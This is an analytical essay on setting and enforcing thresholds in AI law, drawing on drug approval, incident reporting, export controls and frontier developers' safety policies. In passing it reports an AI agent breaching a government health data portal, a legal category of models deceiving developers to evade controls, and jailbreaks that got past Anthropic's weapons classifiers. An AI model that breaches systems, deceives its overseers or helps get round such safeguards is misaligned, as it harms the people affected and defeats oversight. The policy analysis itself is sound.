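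Naci and colleagues estimate that early access still gave older Americans on the Medicare insurance programme about 76,000 extra years of life. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that gain, and 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that later came off the market, so the average is of little use in judging any single approval. Ronnebaum reports that orphan drugs, those for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, were about twice as likely as others to take this route.

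In the larger group of cancer drugs, withdrawal also took longer than full approval, with a median of 3.8 years compared with 3.1. *Comparison of the conditional approvals* gives an average time to withdrawal of five years, and a maximum of just over ten, for cancer drugs approved on trials without a comparison group. A company already selling a drug gains from a slow trial if it expects a poor result. Patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug.

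In 2022 a federal inspector found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule, and Congress responded that year. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA can now withdraw drugs faster and require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and that companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. Delays have continued. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, seven of them by more than a year. The 2022 and 2026 figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the reform helped.

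If an AI rule lets a developer release a model because it passed a quick test, lawmakers can add the FDA's later remedy to the rule. The rule can require the developer to begin the slower study, such as an uplift trial, before release, and state what happens if the results are late. Otherwise the developer has the same reason as drug companies to delay the study.

### What AI developers must report

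The new AI laws collect individual reports of harm, much as drug databases do. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police if people are in imminent danger. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's. New York also has a 24-hour limit for imminent danger.

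The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, a developer that signs should send a first report within two days of learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

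The American definitions are narrow. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four kinds of critical incident in New York:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

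The California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk under the state's law as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Serious incidents can fall below all of these thresholds. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. If nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive OpenAI, New York's definition would probably not cover such a breach, and its 72-hour deadline would never start. Even a broader definition would not guarantee a prompt report, because a deadline that runs from discovery does not start until the developer notices the incident.

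California's emergency office must report to the legislature every year from 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The law's supporters see these reports as evidence for later rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that how the state should sort and prioritise incident information is one of the decisions that will shape the system for years. The Reason Foundation warns in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's paperwork could become a formality, since large developers must send quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed.

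Developers also publish incidents voluntarily. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A company that published none would seem safer by incident count, but it might only have checked less carefully or disclosed less.

### How under-reporting weakens a count

Suppose a law requires an outside review of any developer with five or more reported incidents in a year. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution:

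P(exactly k incidents) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where λ is the number expected. For a developer whose true rate is six a year, the chance of five or more is 71.5% with full reporting. If the developer reports each incident with a probability of one half, the expected number of reports is three, and the chance of reaching five falls to 18.5%. Halving the reports therefore cuts the chance of a review by almost three-quarters.

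The obvious remedy is a lower threshold, but this mostly affects developers who report honestly.

| Expected incidents per year | Share reported | Chance of five or more reports | Chance of three or more reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All | 71.5% | 93.8% |
| 6 | Half | 18.5% | 57.7% |
| 6 | One-tenth | 0.04% | 2.3% |
| 2 | All | 5.3% | 32.3% |

If three reported incidents trigger a review, a safe developer that reports every incident is about 14 times as likely to face one as a dangerous developer that reports a tenth of its incidents. A reporting rate of one-tenth is plausible, given the estimate for serious drug reactions.

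AI incidents are also less independent than the formula assumes. A single flaw can affect thousands of copies of a model on the same day, which makes both very low and very high counts more likely. A rule must specify whether a break-in by many cooperating agents counts as one incident or one per agent.

### Dividing by use

Even complete reports can't show whether one model is more dangerous than another without a measure of how much people use each. European health records provide such a measure for drugs because they show how long patients took them. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* uses these records to reconstruct what researchers could have learned about Vioxx and heart attacks. By the third quarter of 2000, four years before Vioxx was withdrawn, the records showed a 4.5-fold risk of heart attacks. However, the analysts knew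 which drug and which reaction to look for. A regulator in 2000 would have had to pick that result out of thousands of combinations of drugs and reactions.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a trigger that accounts for how long a reactor runs. It divides the reactor's unplanned shutdowns over the past four quarters by its running hours and multiplies by 7,000, roughly the number of hours a plant runs in a year if it operates 80% of the time. Two shutdowns give a rate of 1.75 over 8,000 hours but 3.5 over 4,000 hours, which is above the threshold of 3 for extra inspections. The regulator leaves out plants that ran for fewer than 2,400 hours, because one shutdown could push their rate almost to the threshold.

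For AI agents, the equivalent might be incidents per billion completed tasks. A developer with 12 incidents in four billion tasks has a rate of three per billion, while one with three incidents in 200 million tasks has a rate of 15. A rule based on counts would single out the first developer, even though the second's rate is five times as high. A rule based on rates would have to define a task, since a developer could otherwise lower its rate by splitting each job into smaller tasks.

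A trigger based on an incident rate suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare disasters. If use grows tenfold while the rate halves, five times as many people suffer the harm, even though the rate is now further below the threshold. For incidents that could kill many people, a drafter can instead count incidents and set the threshold at one.

### When reporting becomes expensive

Penalizing companies for the number of incidents they report gives them a reason to hide some. Suppose a fifth report would delay a model's release at a cost of $50 million. California's fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). If a developer hides the fifth incident and has a 20% chance of being caught, it risks an expected fine of at most $200,000 to avoid the $50 million loss. At that detection rate, the fine would have to exceed $250 million for reporting to be cheaper.

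A penalty can also discourage people from taking a safe action if the rule counts that action against them. The nuclear industry raised this concern about the shutdown indicator, which includes shutdowns that operators start by hand. An operator worried about the plant's record might hesitate to shut down the reactor. An AI developer could likewise hesitate to switch off a misbehaving agent if doing so created a reportable incident.

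Higher fines for concealment would help, as would sources outside the company's control, such as the hospital records in the RotaShield case. For AI, the organisations whose systems an agent has entered could report directly, and California's law already protects employees who assess the risk of critical incidents and speak up. If several reports lead only to an investigation, as a drug signal does, a company has less to gain by hiding an incident, and the regulator can reserve costly measures for dangers that the investigation confirms.

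## Setting the number and keeping it current: the record in computer export controls

For AI incidents that could kill many people, a drafter can set the threshold at one incident. Computing power has no natural dividing line, because a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with slightly fewer. Lawmakers still have to pick a number, and someone has to update it as chips and algorithms improve. The United States has been setting and updating limits on exports of powerful computers for decades.

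### What the number should catch

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in damage, and a safety duty would prevent that damage one time in ten. Imposing the duty on a dangerous model would then prevent $100 million in damage on average. If the duty costs $2 million per model, it is worth imposing on any group of models of which more than 2% are dangerous. If it costs $50 million, more than half would have to be dangerous. A law with one cheap duty and one expensive duty may therefore need two thresholds.

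The drafter also has to decide which models the threshold should keep covering. To cover every model above a certain level of danger, it has to fall over time, because better algorithms achieve the same performance with less compute. It has to rise if the aim is to cover only the leading developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that training compute grows 4.6-fold a year. The table assumes that rate, and that the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months.

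| Aim, starting from 10^26 | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cover models as capable as those first covered | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Cover models equally close to the largest | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 |

After two years the two numbers differ by a factor of more than 130, so a fixed number does not serve either aim for long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency that range from threefold to 60-fold, so the gap could be even wider.

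### Seven revisions in eight years

The United States requires licences to export powerful computers to some countries because the machines can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. In the 1990s the government measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), explains that MTOPS measures a machine's raw speed, not how well it performs a particular task.

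The figures from 1996 onwards apply to buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Until August 2000, military buyers there faced a lower threshold, shown in brackets.

| Revision | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (12,500) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

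The threshold rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every ten months, as ordinary machines caught up with it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as fast enough for the government to treat it as a weapon.

Officials often had little evidence for the new numbers. GAO found that the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that neither showed that powerful computers were too widely available to control nor examined what countries of concern could do with them. After the change, the number of licences fell from 395 a year, and exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military. In 1997, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, companies shipped several machines to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China without a licence.

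Congress responded by making exporters notify the government before such sales. It also required the President to justify each increase by addressing whether foreign companies sold comparable machines, what military uses the newly freed computers would have, and how those uses would affect national security. An increase could take effect only after a waiting period, which was 180 days at first and later 60. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) notes that increases announced in August 2000 did not fully take effect until the next fiscal year because of the wait.

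A waiting period gives legislators time to object, but it also means the threshold is out of date before it applies. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives, AI training compute grows by over a quarter in 60 days and more than doubles in 180.

### How the 2002 increase went wrong

The last MTOPS increase, from 85,000 to 190,000, began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Companies told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would become widely available in early 2002. These servers ran at close to 190,000 MTOPS, so the old limit would soon have restricted a common product.

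For GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted the ten companies that the President's report had named as makers of these servers. Only Unisys was producing them in May 2002. Some of the others had no plans to make them because they saw no software or demand for them. The Commerce Department had not checked the forecast with a formal study of foreign suppliers, and senior officials told GAO they lacked the resources for such studies.

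The old limit had also put little burden on the industry. In 2001 the department received 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Raising the limit too early let buyers obtain machines they had struggled to build themselves, whereas raising it after such machines were widely available would have meant more paperwork for exporters.

The 190,000 MTOPS threshold was even less justified as a limit on military danger. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based it on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military applications. According to GAO, computers at or below that threshold met 98% of the Defense Department's needs. A 2001 report by the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. A threshold based on that danger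 would have been one-nineteenth of the one the President chose.

The State Department conceded that the justification had gaps but defended the decision. It argued that the government could no longer control powerful computers effectively, because a country could link many small ones together. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found, however, that a linked cluster did not match a single powerful machine. GAO added that clusters were hard to operate without the manufacturer's software. If the State Department was right, though, raising the threshold would do little to fix the problem, because the speed of each machine was no longer the right thing to measure.

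In 2000, GAO had already reported that government specialists and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was outdated and invalid for licensing decisions. The measure did not account for new processor designs or clustering. An advisory committee examined three alternatives, but none solved the clustering problem. The President could raise the number, but Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in 2002 that replacing the measure would require a change in the law. The government's own review of alternatives had no deadline.

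A new unit, the weighted teraflop, replaced the old one in 2006. It is the number of trillions of calculations per second on 64-bit numbers, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The new threshold was 0.75, so a computer without vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion calculations per second. GAO found in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the President had again not fully met the requirements of the 1998 law. Congress had specified what evidence the President must provide, but an increase in the threshold could go ahead without it.

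The United States had also raised its threshold without the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (33 in 2002) that coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The other members' threshold was still 28,000 MTOPS when the American one reached 190,000. American exporters gained an advantage over foreign competitors, and State Department officials warned that later agreements might be harder to reach.

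### AI chips: a new measure after each new product

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the chips used to train AI models. It scored each chip by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

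Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also met the 600-gigabyte condition. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a slower connection. Nvidia later adapted its more powerful H100 in the same way.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
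| A100 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 |
| H800, for China | About 15,800 | 400 |
| H20, for China | About 2,370 | 900 |

The department removed the connection-speed criterion in October 2023. A chip now required a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density rule, a manufacturer could have avoided the licence requirement by dividing one powerful processor into several small ones. A lower band of restrictions began at 2,400 for most chips, and Nvidia designed the H20 to score just below that.

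The H20 complied with the rule but had only 15% of the H100's processing score, while the A800 had kept all of the A100's. A product designed to stay below a threshold is therefore a sign that the rule has failed only if the maker didn't have to give up the ability that worried the government.

But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can generate a model's answers, so the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its score. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, citing its memory and connection speeds. The government relented that summer.

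In January 2026 the department, which had previously presumed that it would refuse licence applications for China, agreed to consider case by case any chip with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualified, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800. The rules thus have one threshold above which a chip needs a licence and a much higher one above which the application has little chance of approval. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive was still urging the United States to maintain its limits on chip exports while working with China on safety.

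### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The EU and the US set their thresholds for AI models within weeks of each other in late 2023. EU negotiators agreed in December on 10^25 operations, which was below the largest models of the time. The original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all released or announced by then, are among the models that Epoch AI lists as having used more. The American threshold of 10^26 was above the largest models and left room for one more generation. Grok 3 became the first known model to exceed it, 16 months after it was set. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for either number.

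To forecast how many models will exceed a threshold, Epoch AI projects the largest training run in each year from hardware spending, chip prices and the length of training. It then assumes the year's other models are spread below that size as they have been since 2010, and counts those above the threshold. The results vary widely with the assumptions.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
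|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

Spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches about $1 trillion in the aggressive one. All the counts leave out models that are not notable, for example because few people use or cite them, and they treat a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. A regulator that counted each version separately would count more models.

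The lower threshold will catch more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. These figures are counts of models, but most of the laws' duties and costs fall on companies. Two hundred models from six developers would burden the industry much less than one model from each of two hundred start-ups, and neither forecast shows how the models will be divided among companies.

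### Three ways to keep the number current

The European Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, and can add other benchmarks and indicators. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Congress set up a similar arrangement for computers, in which the executive could change the number and legislators could block the change. Like the American President, the Commission might raise the number under pressure from industry. But it can add new measures without waiting for a new law, which the Commerce Department could not do in 2002.

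California reviews its definition every year, but the review produces only recommendations. If legislators pass a bill in 2027, it will normally take effect in January 2028. By then, if efficiency doubles every nine months, a developer will need about 60% less compute than in December 2026 to produce an equally capable model. However, this process protects companies from sudden changes and keeps the decision with elected members.

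A third method sets the threshold relative to the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" this way. A law could also use a numerical version, covering every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used for the largest. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's forecast (last column), such a rule would cover 11 new models in 2030, so the workload would stay manageable without anyone revising the fraction.

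A relative threshold can also exempt a model that is as dangerous as before. Suppose the largest model took 10^27 operations to train and the threshold is a tenth of that, 10^26. If a competitor then trains one with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 is no longer covered, even though its developer has changed nothing. The rule also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

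Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They identify three obstacles: companies dislike surprises, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law too far, and agencies may lack expertise. Their remedies include reviews on a fixed schedule, a well-resourced agency to carry them out, and a clause stating the law's purpose. Such a clause might limit future updates to the most advanced models, or to those that materially increase a named risk. It would have helped with the MTOPS threshold, which officials changed to follow the market although the law was meant to address military danger.

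*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of that working group, recommends that lawmakers provide a way to replace the measure as well as the number. In computer export controls, MTOPS was replaced six years after GAO reported that experts considered it invalid.

### Should the American threshold fall to 10^25?

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law covering companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company added that dangerous models may need less compute over time, so a threshold based on capabilities may later make sense.

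California may move first. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen the state's frontier AI law. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* (2026) that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25. The state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor, and some OpenAI employees have endorsed it. Some duties would apply to every frontier developer, and the strictest only to those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

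The main argument for the change is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, although some of them advanced the frontier. A law meant to cover such models has to set a lower threshold.

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, opposes the lower figure. In a post on 17 October, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his further argument, from 30 November, that leading models now take roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than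 smaller rivals.

Training costs support Sacks on one point. By Meta's figures for Llama 3.1, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about eight million chip-hours on H100s. At $2 an hour, renting the chips costs about $16 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. As chips improve, the compute condition will exclude fewer companies.

Under Anthropic's proposal, though, a start-up would also have to meet one of the financial conditions. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, counts only five companies that now meet both: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. It argues that the plan would protect those five by making later entrants pay for a full set of safety staff, outside assessments and reports. A growing company would indeed face those costs on reaching $500 million in revenue, but few start-ups ever earn that much.

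The objection is stronger against AB 1. Its basic duties would apply at 10^25 with no minimum revenue or research budget, and its stricter tier would start at a tenth of the research spending in Anthropic's proposal. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would bring more companies under the state's rules.

Much of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. Sacks compares 10^25 with the largest models and correctly finds it far behind, since a hundredfold gap is about three years of growth. Anthropic's evidence is about what a model can do with a given amount of compute. For a law about catastrophic risk, what a model can do is a better guide than how it compares with the largest models, and that favours the lower number.

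The lower threshold would not last long either. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets two and a half years of progress, or less than seven months at the fastest rate Barnett cites.

Arnold and Bernardo argue that changing the threshold is often a poor way to ease the burden on particular groups of companies. They suggest lighter duties for small developers, and exemptions for models that have been in use for months without adding to a specific risk. Combined with a threshold of 10^25, these measures would meet much of Sacks's objection while still covering efficient models. The state would need enough expert staff to decide the applications, and in 2002 the Commerce Department did not have enough for its own studies.

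## Deciding who measures and who declares the threshold crossed

Someone must be able to measure whether a threshold has been crossed, and someone must have the authority to declare it crossed. With training compute, both jobs are fairly simple because an auditor can check how long the chips ran. Whether a model could help a novice make a weapon is a matter of judgement, and the people who know the model best usually work for the company that wants to release it. A law can leave the judgement to them, require an outside audit, place an evaluator inside the company or assign it to a regulator. Companies have done most of the measuring so far, so most of the evidence comes from their own policies.

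### Three companies that judge themselves

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, grouping safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Later versions tied the levels to capability thresholds. If a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the policy required ASL-3 safeguards, which gave stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's own employees ran the tests, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed the threshold.

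The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each danger OpenAI tracks. A model's capability is "High" if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open a new route. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. A group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee.

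Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, because the company tests its models at intervals and a model could cross a level between two tests. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a plan for safeguards.

In each case the company chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what to do. All three companies also allowed themselves to do less if competitors were less careful. For example, OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so.

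### What ASL-3 achieved

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not found that the model crossed the CBRN threshold. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), the company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

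Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. His account is an insider's defense of his own work, but it includes much that is unflattering to the company.

Karnofsky counts the defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, as a partial success. Anthropic built classifiers that screen conversations for help with weapons, and researchers gave this work priority largely because the policy required it. Other teams had to fit the classifiers into the company's systems, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get partners to run them too. Many of these people had other priorities, but they cooperated because the target was public and the company's leaders backed it. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have reached the same standard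 without such a target, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that someone could still jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of work, a small obstacle to anyone serious about building a biological weapon. The example he cited involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's protections did not cover. One of the researchers behind that example then reported that their team had later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that the flaw had since been patched. The trigger made misuse harder, but these figures suggest that a skilled team could still manage it.

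The security half of ASL-3 went less well. Employees disagreed about whether the standard required protection against sophisticated colleagues with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky thinks including that protection was unrealistic in the time available, but leaving it out made the goal not very ambitious. He also worries that Anthropic neglected routine security because it concentrated on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its network. A precisely defined threshold can still lead to a poor outcome if the required safeguards are vague.

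Publishing the evidence helped without relying on penalties. Anthropic wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When employees later proposed weakening a safeguard or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

### The grey zone

The next level, ASL-4, was much more demanding. People generally understood it to require protecting the model's weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar extent.

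When METR and Karnofsky first promoted these policies in 2023, they expected a company in this position to sound an alarm. If it continued because less careful rivals were racing ahead, it would admit that its models were dangerous and call on governments to act. That plan depended on tests showing when a model became dangerous. In practice, a company may lose the ability to show that the risk is low long before it can persuade anyone else that the risk is high. Karnofsky calls this interval a "grey zone".

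Karnofsky's main example is ASL-3. More than nine months after activating the protections, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk had been high. A company that stopped development in the grey zone would give up its position without being able to prove that stopping was justified. Karnofsky expects that outsiders would think it was raising a false alarm, and that some competitors would use the pause to catch up and recruit its staff.

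If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the CBRN-4 threshold or the highest threshold for automated AI research, its policy would have required a costly pause or slowdown that Karnofsky thought would do the public little good. He describes the resulting "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to judge that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. His account of the pressure is strong evidence, since he felt it himself and had little reason to invent it. His view of the decisions is weaker evidence because he was advising the people who made them.

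Version 3.0, which Anthropic released in February 2026, separates three things that the old policy had combined:

- The safeguards needed at the highest capability levels became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic no longer implies it will meet alone.
- Risk Reports describe how dangerous the company's models are, including those it uses only internally.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable.

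Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections but dropped the implied promise to pause. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If it misses a goal in the Roadmap, the consequences are embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. Karnofsky argues that people will assess risk more honestly when their conclusion does not commit them to something they consider unreasonable.

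### Did Anthropic loosen its promises as they came due?

Habryka considers the rewrite a broken promise. He says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some said it was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He had told them that such protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it applied. The old policy allowed revisions, but Habryka compares the rewrite to a website promising never to share private messages, then changing its privacy policy and sharing them.

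Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier statements Habryka quoted, answered that he had only been describing the policy at the time, which did set out when the company would pause. He added that the policies were always meant to lead to regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely, so the new version relies on transparency instead. Karnofsky points out that METR's original proposal and his own writing contained escape clauses for companies whose rivals did not follow. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving many people the impression that it had made a binding promise.

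The timing fits both accounts. Anthropic dropped the implied pause before declaring that any model had reached the thresholds for one, but its leaders already thought they might reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal. The critics can reply that a company learns how burdensome a promise will be only as the time to keep it approaches, so a promise it can revise gives the least protection when protection is most needed.

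State law only partly closes this gap. New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the fine doesn't stop the developer from weakening the framework first. Lawmakers could require a waiting period before a weaker version takes effect, or let a regulator reject it. Either measure would also slow changes that improve safety, and Karnofsky blames this kind of inflexibility for many of the old policy's faults.

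### A threshold met on expectation

The policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research soon became a test of whether lighter consequences lead to franker findings. It applies if AI speeds up the company's progress enough, or if the company expects it to. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

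METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The team compared Anthropic's recent rate of progress with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

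| METR's estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 | Would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 | – |

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. These estimates could not settle whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two, since nearly every range in the table includes values above and below two. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others; either could explain the 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased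 models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its rate of progress and on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

If a company can declare a threshold crossed based on a forecast, it is less likely to miss the crossing, because it doesn't have to wait for proof. It can also act without settling whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a measurement, so the company has more freedom to choose when to declare. The episode gives Karnofsky's argument some support, since Anthropic declared the threshold crossed once doing so no longer implied a pause. But three months earlier the company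 had published the more reassuring side of an estimate that was almost exactly two, so removing the heavy penalty may not have removed all the pressure against declaring, and the company was also about to sell shares to the public.

Readers outside the company cannot judge the matter themselves. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and indicate which findings depended on them. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder to accept a conclusion on trust.

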